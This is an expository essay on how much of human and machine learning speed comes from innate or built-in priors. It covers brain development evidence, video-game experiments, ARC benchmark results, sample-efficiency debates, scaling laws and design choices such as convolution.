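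Attention biases select what a young animal learns from. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes cites evidence that the human brainstem directs newborns' attention to faces and speech. The infant then gets a lot of practice with both, although the genome contains no description of its mother's face and no words of its language.

A genome can also specify knowledge or behaviour directly. Rats avoid the smell of fox urine without having to learn that foxes are dangerous, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles heading for the sea.

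Knowing that a bias is innate is not enough to know how much the genome specifies and how much the brain must learn. A bias towards faces is domain-specific and so counts in favour of nativism by Long's definition, but it might take very little of the genome to specify and leave almost everything about faces to be learned.

### Newborn animals and human infants

Experiments that control an animal's upbringing can separate what it inherits from what it learns from its parents. Zador describes one with deer mice, whose species dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents, so they don't learn the difference by imitation. They might inherit a fixed digging routine, or a preference for long tunnels that they learn to satisfy through practice.

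Experiments on navigation show how innate structure and learning can work together. Some cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, each become active only when a rat is in a particular place, and together they form a map. Such a map appears the first time rat pups explore an open space outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate. The content is learned, because the map changes whenever the animal enters a new environment.

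Evidence from human infants is harder to interpret because they have more time to learn before anyone tests them. The psychologist Susan Carey, whose work Cain describes, argues that infants understand objects before they could have learned about them by exploring the world. For instance, they expect objects to move along continuous paths, without vanishing from one place and reappearing in another. But Byrnes points out that even a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds. The infants in the rotating-screen experiment were a month older, and although most could not have explored much with their hands, they had watched a great many objects move.

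Carey also makes an argument that does not depend on age. Nobody has defined concepts such as "object" and "cause" in purely perceptual terms, so she doubts that a child could construct them from perception. But learners can acquire categories that nobody can define, which weakens the argument. Neural networks, for example, learn to recognise cats even though no one can define "cat" in terms of pixels. Recognising cats may, however, require much less than understanding causes.

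Some well-known findings about newborns may not be real. Byrnes notes that researchers have disputed for decades whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, though two widely respected books report that they do. Babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so the behaviour might just be a general response to anything interesting.

### The dispute over faces

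People and other primates have brain regions that respond especially to faces. Damage to one of them, the fusiform face area, can leave a person unable to recognise faces but still fairly good at recognising other things. Barrett (2013), in *A Hierarchical Model of the Evolution of Human Brain Specializations*, sets out two explanations. Evolution may have produced the area for recognising faces, or it may have produced a system that becomes expert in whatever objects a person sees often, which for nearly everyone include faces. Experiments that trained people on unfamiliar objects support the second explanation, because the face area came to respond to those objects too.

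Zador cites a contrary finding. Monkeys raised without ever seeing a face preferred faces the first time they saw them, so something about faces must be innate. But a preference for faces is much less than the ability to tell them apart, and it need not come from the face area. If the brainstem draws attention to faces and a general system learns to tell them apart, that would explain both the monkeys' preference and the results of the training experiments.

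Barrett warns against treating evidence of learning as evidence against evolved specialisation. The face area becomes more finely tuned as children grow up, but evolution may have favoured a developmental process that uses experience in this way. He suggests that a region receiving two very different kinds of input might split into two modules, each gradually adapting to one kind. He also thinks selection for recognising faces is quite likely, since many primates live in groups and can tell individuals apart.

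Barrett is right that learned and evolved are not opposites, but this makes his position hard to test, because both accounts predict that the face area becomes more specialised with experience. A region that split in response to any two kinds of input would be domain-general by Long's definition, even if natural selection had produced the ability to split.

### What rewired and blind brains show

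The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning, yet it looks fairly similar throughout. This suggests to many researchers that it runs one learning algorithm on different inputs. Byrnes accepts this hypothesis, known as *cortical uniformity*, with qualifications. The number of layers ranges from three to more than six, and cell shapes vary too. But he points out that the types of cortex change gradually from one to the next, which he would expect from one algorithm with different settings but not from unrelated algorithms.

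Anatomy alone is weak evidence of what knowledge a brain region contains. In the experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues, a network that could already recognise digits had the same layout as an untrained one and differed only in its connection strengths. Two similar-looking patches of cortex could likewise contain quite different innate knowledge.

An experiment on ferrets is more informative because the researchers changed the input and observed the result. Cannell reports that they rerouted the nerve pathways from the ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. The region developed feature detectors like those of the visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it. So whatever is innate in the auditory cortex does not restrict it to sound. The rewired region worked less well than normal visual cortex, which Cannell suggests may be partly because of the surgery.

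Innate programmes may still have guided the development of the ferrets' auditory cortex. Barrett argues that brain tissue can inherit several possible courses of development, with the input determining which one it follows. On this view, visual signals might have set off an evolved programme for building visual circuits. The experiment also only replaced one sense with another, so it does not show that any part of the cortex could perform any function, such as language or planning.

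Some blind people find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes. Cannell cites a 2011 brain-imaging study that found they process the echoes mainly in what is normally visual cortex. Evolution is unlikely to have prepared this region specifically for echoes from clicks, so learning must explain much of the ability. But the region might be innately suited to working out where things are, whichever sense supplies the information.

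Brain areas also sit in much the same places in nearly everyone. Cannell admits that this seems to strongly favour evolved modularity. Barrett describes a common alternative explanation, that signals from the eyes, ears and other sources arrive in the same places in everyone, so the areas that learn to process them form there too. Shared locations are therefore good evidence of an innate layout, which universal learners also need, but much weaker evidence of innate knowledge. Barrett adds that gene activity varies between regions, which may influence how each region organises itself.

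### Cannell's case and its critics

Cannell considers the results from ferrets and blind people decisive against evolved modularity, at least in the cortex. He takes evolved modularity to mean that particular cortical regions depend on complex innate circuits for particular tasks. The results are strong evidence against that version, but much weaker evidence against Barrett's version, in which modules need the right input to develop, and hardly any evidence against innate circuits outside the cortex.

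Cannell also argues that extra genetic code uses energy every time a cell divides, that evolution finds short solutions far more easily than long ones, and that much of the genome has to specify other organs and the basic machinery of cells. He concedes that these considerations are hard to quantify. The small codes in the experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that some specialised skills need very little space.

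The commenter who criticised Cannell's essay also objected that damage to a particular brain region can cause a specific disability, such as face blindness, from which people often do not fully recover. Cannell replied that this would happen on either view, because destroying a region destroys whatever it has learned. He is right about injuries in adults, but his reply is weaker for malformations, which the commenter also mentioned. A person born with a malformed region had learned nothing there to lose, and one would expect a truly universal learner to use another region instead.

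Cannell argues that some young mammals are so capable at birth because small, short-lived animals have less to gain from learning and so rely more on innate circuits, many of them in the brainstem. In experiments he cites, removing the cortex impaired movement much less in rabbits than in large primates, with cats and dogs in between. This shows that the cortex matters more in some species than in others, but not that it acquired its abilities through learning. Foals also don't fit his explanation well, since horses are large and long-lived but can walk within hours of birth.

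Cannell estimates that, measured as information, 99.999 per cent of the adult mind comes from culture. Even if this is correct, the remaining fraction could matter a great deal, because a small amount of information can have a large influence. An innate reward for company or bias towards speech takes few bits to specify, but it shapes a child's learning for years.

### Parts that learn and parts that steer

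Byrnes proposes that the cortex is largely general and that other parts of the brain hold a substantial set of innate instincts. In his account, more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch", meaning that a region's signals are no more useful than chance until it has learned something during the animal's life. He calls these regions, which include the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, the *learning subsystem*. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, is the *steering subsystem*, which contains innate reactions and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals.

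Byrnes accepts that a subsystem that learns from scratch is not a blank slate, because it has innate learning rules, connections between regions and settings such as the speed of learning at each age. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a similar division but goes further, claiming that the cortex begins with equal potential to learn driving, language or anything else. Byrnes's theory does not require equal potential, since even an untrained network can favour some patterns over others.

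The theory could explain why the brain processes vision in both the cortex and a part of the brainstem called the superior colliculus. Mice run away from a dark shape that expands overhead, which is often a bird of prey. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, any neurons that come to represent such shapes will vary from mouse to mouse. The genome therefore cannot specify a connection from those neurons to the circuit for running away, but it can specify one from a fixed detector in the brainstem, and mice appear to have such a circuit.

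Byrnes's theory predicts that any useful behaviour newborns have not learned comes from outside the cortex. In support, he cites a 2023 paper in which Blumberg and Adolph argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and only slowly begins to during the first year. The theory conflicts with core knowledge if the innate systems for objects and number are supposed to be in the cortex. If Byrnes is right, infants would have to learn what they know about objects in their first months or get it from the brainstem. Experiments that measure only how long infants look at something cannot distinguish these possibilities.

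Byrnes also compares the size of the telencephalon, which largely overlaps with the cortex and striatum, across species. It makes up 87 per cent of the brain in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 51 per cent in chickens and 22 per cent in frogs. He infers that flexible intelligence requires a greatly enlarged learning subsystem. The trend fits his theory, but it cannot show that the enlarged parts learn from scratch, since a nativist could say that they contain more innate modules.

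If Byrnes is right, someone building a generally intelligent machine could leave out most human instincts, including hunger, fear of spiders and even the social instincts. He thinks the machine would need a learning system and a few innate drives, such as curiosity and perhaps an interest in people and language. Without some direction, he suggests, a curious machine might spend its time finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds.

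How much work that would leave depends on how complicated the learning system is. By Byrnes's definition, the cortex would still learn from scratch if it used 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places, although he doubts that it does. Expecting a single compact algorithm therefore also requires assuming cortical uniformity. The genome limits that complexity, since the inherited instructions for building a human learner fit into 750 megabytes, plus whatever else a fertilised egg supplies. But short instructions can be very hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce these.

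## How much of human learning speed comes from prior knowledge

The genome limits how much detail people can inherit, but an adult trying something new can also draw on years of experience. Researchers can measure how much this prior knowledge helps by giving people tasks where they can't use it, or by giving the knowledge to a machine. Video games suit both experiments because researchers can change how a game looks without changing how it works, and can count every move.

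### Taking prior knowledge away from people

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. Players got no instructions. The team redrew the game to hide certain visual cues without changing the rules, layout or shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

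| Version of the game | What players could no longer rely on | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | Knowing what each object is for | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies and fire for ladders | The same, with false cues instead | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | Seeing which things are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
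| Empty space filled with textures | Seeing where one can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Textures, with every platform and ladder drawn differently | Expecting things that look alike to behave alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All of these cues hidden together | All of the above | 20 | 40 |

Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about 3 minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

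The players' routes show how they relied on the cues. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With all the cues hidden, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the 20-minute average leaves out those who quit, it understates the slowdown.

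The team also tested a reinforcement-learning program that seeks out unfamiliar situations, using a smaller game because the large one was too hard for it. People finished the small game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses, and needed about 6,500 after the team redrew it. The program needed about 4 million for each version. Hiding what objects were for, which things were objects or where one could walk made no significant difference to the program, which suggests that the redrawn games were not simply more complicated to look at. But it took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which tends to treat similar patterns similarly.

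On the original small game, people were over 1,300 times more efficient than the program. Hiding all the visual cues made people about 11 times slower on the large game. If it slowed them as much on the small one, they would still be, by a rough estimate, over 100 times more efficient than the program. But the players kept much other knowledge, such as that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. When the team also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, its own members struggled to finish, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The elevenfold slowdown is therefore better treated as a minimum estimate of how much prior knowledge contributes.

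Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, a robot could walk to a princess or find rewards hidden in empty space. All 30 human players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Giving human assumptions to a program

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a game-playing program with some built-in prior knowledge. EMPA assumes that a game contains several kinds of object, some of which chase or avoid others. It also assumes that objects affect each other only when they touch, and that a player wins or loses when some kind of object runs out. It has to learn everything else. EMPA plans how to cause contacts it has not yet observed, works out which rules best explain the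 results, and uses those rules to search ahead for a way to win.

The team compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Every object was a plain coloured block, so players couldn't tell what it did from its appearance. The team measured efficiency by combining the share of levels completed with the number of steps taken, and EMPA scored within a factor of ten of people on 79 games. Double DQN, a deep-learning program without EMPA's assumptions, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to solve two levels and failed to solve the other three within a million.

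The bound on a Bayesian learner's extra loss helps to explain this speed. EMPA gives equal weight to every set of rules it can represent. With ten kinds of object there are over 3.6 × 10^37 such sets, so the true set starts with a weight of about 2^−125. EMPA therefore loses at most about 125 bits by not knowing the rules in advance, and a few hundred steps of play can easily supply that much information.

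But EMPA had two large advantages. It received a list of the objects and their positions, so it did not have to recognise them in an image. The designers also wrote the games in the same language EMPA uses for its hypotheses. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the approach would work as well in a world that fits its assumptions less closely.

A commenter under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* sees the two experiments as complementary, because known learning algorithms match people when given good priors, and people become much less impressive when their priors stop working. The commenter infers that the human learning algorithm is probably much like existing ones.

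EMPA needed a good way to use its knowledge that games contain objects and goals. When the team replaced its purposeful exploration with random moves, or removed parts of its planning, it failed to win many games, about as many as Double DQN. But EMPA's exploration and planning also depend on its assumptions about objects and goals, so the experiment does not neatly separate the contribution of the prior from that of the algorithm.

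Neither experiment separates evolved priors from those people learn in childhood. Dubey and colleagues point out that the cues that mattered most are also the ones infants use first. Infants have some notion of an object by about two months and group similar things at three to five months, but recognise particular objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. A nativist might expect this order, but so might an empiricist, since children are likely to learn first what they find useful most often. The players were adults, and their results would be the same whether their knowledge was innate or learned. Tsividis and colleagues credit evolution, development and culture, but don't say how much each contributes.

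### Allowing for priors in a test

If priors have such large effects, a fair comparison of two learners has to allow for what each one starts with. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into new skills across a range of tasks, given how far those tasks differ from what it already knows. He objects to measuring skill alone because developers can raise it as much as they like by adding built-in knowledge or training data. People have to learn chess, so a person's skill at it is a sign of a more general ability, but a chess program's skill may reflect only the work its programmers put in.

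Chollet distinguishes reflexes, learning strategies and knowledge about the world, and would control only for knowledge when measuring intelligence. He thinks intelligence consists of good learning strategies, even if they are innate. But he admits that the line between knowledge and learning strategies is partly subjective. For example, an innate ability to map one's surroundings could count as either. Two researchers who accept his definition could therefore disagree about how intelligent a rat is because they classify this ability differently.

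François Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses puzzles that require no prior knowledge beyond objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. His choice of these four follows the core-knowledge view. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Chollet also recommends that designers build these priors into AI systems by hand. Case and Danger did this in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, with a program that has no neural network and uses core-knowledge patterns to guide its search for short rules that explain a puzzle. It solves 13.3 per cent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026)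 reports that Anthropic's pretrained model scored 90.4 per cent on a separate, semi-private set. Hand-written priors can therefore solve some puzzles with very little computation, but a large pretrained model currently solves a much larger share.

### The latest results on new games

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it in few moves. In July 2026, the best score recorded by ARC Prize, which runs the tests, was 30.2 per cent, by Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent in September, depending on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game.

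The Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write, while the Provider Adapter harness kept its earlier reasoning between moves and condensed long histories to fit in its working memory. OpenAI had designed these features for general use, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described their effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With both settings on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first.

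A harness can affect a model's score more than the amount of reasoning the model does. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best score on the Standard harness. The article also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, as many outlets did, because the figures come from different harnesses.

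The Standard harness score is better for comparing models because it uses the same setup for every company's model. The Provider Adapter score may be fairer for comparing Astra with people, who remember what they have just tried without writing it down. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general settings open to all customers, but not a harness made for the benchmark.

ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of moves among those who completed each level. Astra, running on the Provider Adapter at its maximum reasoning setting, used fewer moves than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on objects, positions and rules in a compact shorthand, much like the descriptions EMPA's designers had built in. So a machine with rich priors can learn some new tasks from as little experience as a person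 needs, without a human genome or childhood.

The result does not show how efficiently Astra acquired those priors. Astra's training counts as experience under Chollet's definition, but ARC Prize counts only moves within the game. ARC Prize controls what the games contain, but not what OpenAI trained Astra on. It also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence as it defines the term.

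Another commenter under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that ARC rewards human visual priors, and cites a paper called *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* A person looking at a coloured grid immediately sees which shapes touch or enclose each other. A model that receives the grid as rows of numbers first has to reconstruct the shapes, so it might fail a puzzle whose rule it could have worked out. This is a good reason to doubt that low scores show poor learning, but much less of a reason to doubt Astra's high scores.

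### How large the data gap is

Two essays from 2026 disagree about why machines need more data than people to learn. Dwarkesh Patel thinks people learn in a fundamentally more efficient way. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a reply to Steven Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard, argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons.

Language models train on far more text than people encounter. Patel's figure of 200 million words by adulthood assumes 2,000 words an hour. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* lists several open models trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which is 75,000 to 200,000 times as many, well short of the millionfold gap Patel mentions. The post puts a 12-year-old's 100 million words at roughly four orders of magnitude below a leading model's training data, but its own figures give a gap of more than five.

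The post replies that children also see, hear and touch the things that words describe. It estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information a second, or 2.4 × 10^15 bits by the age of 12. Forty trillion tokens, at about four bits each, contain 1.6 × 10^14 bits, so the child would have received about 15 times more. The post accepts that a lot of this is repetitive. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives billions of bits and learns almost nothing. Patel puts all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would mean the models received far more data. Because these estimates differ so much, we can't tell from counting bits which learner had more useful data.

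Patel and Byrnes make a stronger argument from people who are born without a sense. Byrnes believes that vision supplies over 99 per cent of the brain's sensory data, though he has not checked the figure. Yet people born blind are just as intelligent as everyone else, so the quantity of visual data cannot be why people learn quickly. Sensory experience may still matter, because blind children handle objects, move about and perceive the results of their actions through other senses, and a modest amount of such experience may contribute more to learning than a great deal of video.

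Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully intelligent. This argument is less convincing because he gives no estimate of how many words they take in, and a deaf child in a signing family may see about as much language as a hearing child hears.

### Driving and the cost of one more skill

Patel also compares teenagers with self-driving cars. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's 16 years of experience with the physical world, he says, Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives mileages that can be used to check this. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the 10 billion miles driven with Tesla's software would take over 330 million hours, or about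 3,600 times as long. Waymo's 200 million road miles would take about 70 times as long as the teenager's 16 years. These ratios are rough, because Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles and neither company necessarily learns from every mile.

The post attributes much of this gap to hardware. The computer in Tesla's current cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, while the brain has around 150 trillion synapses. Companies have to use a small network because it must fit in the car, and a small network needs more data to reach the same performance. This explanation fits robots less well. Patel says a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, yet millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not taught AI systems to do complex, open-ended work with the same machines.

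Patel's best argument is that models still need much more teaching than educated people do to learn a new skill, even after pretraining. If trillions of tokens merely substitute for evolution and childhood, a pretrained model should be about as well prepared as an educated adult, and should need little extra teaching for each further skill. But AI companies still hire hundreds of experts to teach a model each new professional skill, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

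In-context learning is the main reason to doubt this, because a model that can use unfamiliar software after reading the manual once has learned something from very little. Astra's results on new games support the same doubt. However, a professional skill takes a lot of unwritten judgement as well as a short set of rules, and a company that sells the model wants it to be right nearly every time. Companies also have little reason to limit the number of examples if more of them make a better product, so what they spend on examples does not measure the minimum a model needs. Patel's argument shows that large amounts of data are still the standard way to add reliable skills. This is a real difference from people, though perhaps not a hundred-thousand-fold one.

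### Whether a larger model would close the gap

The brain has far more connections than a leading model has parameters, and larger models learn more from the same data. Could size explain the gap? Patel uses a *scaling law*, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs, to argue that it could not. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known one in 2022, in what people call the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

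loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. A and B are constants, about 406 and 411.

Training takes computation in proportion to N × D. Suppose a developer has split a fixed amount of computation in the best way between parameters and data. A slightly larger model trained on slightly less data would then do no better, which requires

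0.34 × A / N^0.34 = 0.28 × B / D^0.28.

The parameter term A / N^0.34 is therefore 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. With infinitely many parameters it would disappear, and the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss. Since the data term grows only as D^0.28 shrinks, the amount of data could fall by a factor of

1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

So even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the original data. The result does not depend much on the exact constants. If both exponents were 0.35, for example, the model would need about a seventh of the data.

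The saving depends on the starting point. Developers often train small models on far more data than the best split would require, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the same formula gives a saving of about 55-fold. Size could therefore matter more for a small model, such as the one in a Tesla, than for the largest language models, but a 55-fold saving is still far less than 100,000-fold.

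Another problem with applying the formula to people is that it measures loss rather than skill. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that language models were already better than people at predicting the next token in 2022. People reason, work and hold conversations with a much higher loss, so a model may need less data to match their skills than to reach its present loss.

The formula also describes only one family of models, trained in one way, so it cannot predict what a different architecture or training method would do. Going through the same text up to four times works almost as well as using new text each time. Patel would accept much of this, since he concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The calculation does support the narrower claim that making today's models bigger would not give them human sample efficiency. It doesn't show whether the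 human curve is better because of the learning algorithm or because of what people know beforehand.

### Whether people have a better learning algorithm

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in November 2025 that human learning speed comes at least partly from the learning algorithm. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving, but mathematics and programming are too recent for it to have prepared people for them. People still learn these subjects quickly, which suggests that they have a better way of learning in general.

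People may instead learn quickly by reusing older abilities. Someone learning geometry can draw on a sense of space, and someone learning to program can draw on language and years of following instructions. If this explanation is right, people should learn new subjects much faster when they resemble familiar ones.

Chollet cites evidence that people's problem-solving ability depends on prior knowledge. People are very good at finding a short route that visits every point on a map, if there are not too many points. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. A powerful general algorithm should handle both tasks, but only the first resembles finding one's way. People are also good at puzzles in two dimensions, worse in three and practically helpless in four. The experiment by Dubey and colleagues fits this explanation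 too. Video games are much newer than mathematics, yet people learned the original version of the game quickly, largely because it looked like the world they knew.

Reuse of older abilities does not fully answer Sutskever's argument, though. Language models also have many older abilities to draw on, since their training data include a great deal of mathematics and code. If people get more out of what they already know, that is an advantage in learning. Children also spend years on mathematics at school, so they are quick only by comparison with machines. Mathematics and programming are recent, which is good evidence against an innate module for each, but this does not show whether human speed comes from a better algorithm or from older knowledge that happens to be widely useful.

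Work on machines shows more directly that a better algorithm can learn from less data. In *model-based* reinforcement learning, a program learns a model that predicts the results of its actions, then tries out possible actions in that model. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes one such system from 2024, EfficientZero V2. It samples a few possible actions, simulates the most promising ones further ahead, and chooses between them. It also reanalyzes its old games with its latest model to learn more from each.

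EfficientZero V2 learned 26 Atari games from about two hours of play each, without any human knowledge of what the pictures meant. Its median score was 1.29 on a scale where the human score is 1, and it beat people on 15 games. It did best at fast games that reward the player often. On Private Eye, which requires long exploration before any reward, it scored about 100 points, while people scored roughly 70,000. The post's explanation is that people know what to look for in such games and the program does not. If that is right, planning can make up for missing priors when rewards are frequent, but not when a learner must explore for a long time before receiving any.

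Byrnes doubts that we can learn much about people from such results. He compares them to AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which played 40 million games against itself. He would still count all 40 million if it had played only 100 real games to learn the rules and simulated the rest. People cannot practise in their heads on that scale, because someone imagining a game is not paying attention to anything else. A commenter suggested that the brain might run fast simulations unconsciously, but Byrnes finds this implausible.

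His objection is fair if the aim is to explain the brain, but a developer with little real data and plenty of computing power can still benefit from imagined practice. The post's author gives about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. The author estimates that running that version would take over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current car computer.

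## How machines get their priors: by design, from data or by search

EfficientZero V2 begins with a planning method that its designers wrote, and Astra begins with whatever training has put into its parameters. A developer can also use a computer to search for a better way to learn. A designer has to know what to assume, training requires suitable data, and a search requires a lot of computing power and a way to score the results.

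### Priors by design

*Convolution* is the best-known assumption that engineers build into neural networks. Suppose one layer of a network turns a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels into a map of the same size that marks the edges in the picture. If every pixel could affect every point on the map, the layer would need 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, adjustable weights. A convolutional layer instead calculates each point from the three-by-three block of pixels around it, with the same nine weights everywhere:

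map(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) × pixel(i + a, j + b),

where a and b each take the values −1, 0 and 1.

The designer of a convolutional network assumes that nearby pixels are the most closely related, and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A network that learns to detect a cat's ear in one corner of a picture can therefore detect one anywhere. The developer can write or change this assumption in a few lines of code, but has to train the network again after changing it.

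In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) calls convolution the prior that made deep learning work. He quotes Yann LeCun's 1989 paper on the technique, which concluded that generalisation improves with the amount of built-in knowledge. In a public debate in 2017, Marcus listed ten things that might need to be innate in a machine, including representations of objects, places and causes. By then LeCun took a very different view, and he replied that none of them did.

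Marcus's main example is a series of game-playing programs from DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and its successor AlphaZero did the same for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero said that the program started as a blank slate and learned without human knowledge. To check this, Marcus writes cognition as a function of four things:

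cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be very small.

AlphaGo Zero's designers built several priors into it. They gave it the rules of Go, a representation of the board, and convolutional layers, which suit Go because most patterns of stones work the same way across the board, except near the edges. They also gave it *Monte Carlo tree search*, a procedure that tries out sequences of moves and countermoves and keeps statistics on how they turn out. Another routine used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. The designers left this routine out of AlphaZero's chess version because chess has no such symmetry.

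By contrast, DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. Marcus suspects it would have failed at Go, and infers that the later programs owed part of their strength to what their designers built in, but he reports no test of this. His criticism of the phrase "blank slate" still holds, because nobody disputes what the designers supplied.

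Marcus also expected each kind of task to need its own innate machinery, such as operations on sentence structure for language and geometric primitives for scenes. This prediction has held up badly for language. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) observe in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that large language models handle grammar better than any earlier software, apparently without any bias specific to language. Some of AlphaZero's game-specific parts have also proved unnecessary. EfficientZero V2 has no built-in game rules and keeps only a planning procedure, which applies to any game.

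Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" gives reason to expect this. Sutton argued that in chess, Go, speech and vision, hand-built knowledge helped at first, but the general methods of search and learning overtook it as computing power became cheaper. AlphaZero supports both Marcus and Sutton, because Marcus counts tree search as innate machinery, while Sutton counts it as a general method that improves with more computing power.

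In 2020 Google researchers introduced the *vision transformer*, which assumes much less about pictures than a convolutional network does. It cuts a picture into small squares and treats them much like the words of a sentence, so that any square can influence any other from the first layer onwards. The network has to learn, from data, that neighbouring squares usually belong together. After training on about a million pictures, it did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size. It overtook them only when trained on much larger collections, of up to 300 million pictures.

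Nativists can fairly claim that every successful system has built-in structure, and that the right structure greatly reduces the data needed. Sutton's side can claim that the structure worth keeping has mostly been general, and that more specific assumptions become less useful as data and computing power grow. The two claims are compatible. The vision transformer result also fits the bounds on a learner's error, in which the prior matters most when there are few examples.

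### Learning to learn from data

In Zador's terms, a language model has an outer loop, pretraining, which is much like evolution in animals, and an inner loop, in-context learning. The model loses what it learns from a prompt when the session ends.

A language model develops its inner loop, the ability to learn as it reads, without anyone programming it. Training to predict text rewards this ability because each document has its own subject, characters and vocabulary, so a model that has learned something from the first nine pages can predict the tenth better.

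A model needs a lot of text before it can learn from examples in its prompt. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that models trained on at most 100 million words could not do this reliably. They cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A 12-year-old has heard only about as many words as those models were trained on, yet can already learn a great deal from a few examples. Something other than predicting that much text must give children this ability, whether it is innate or comes from their other experience.

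Priors from pretraining are also hard to edit. Developers can't look up an assumption among billions of parameters and rewrite it, so they usually change the data and train further, or start again.

*Meta-learning* gives a developer more control because it explicitly trains for a good starting point for later learning. McCoy and Griffiths used it to transfer a prior from a Bayesian learner to a neural network in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025).

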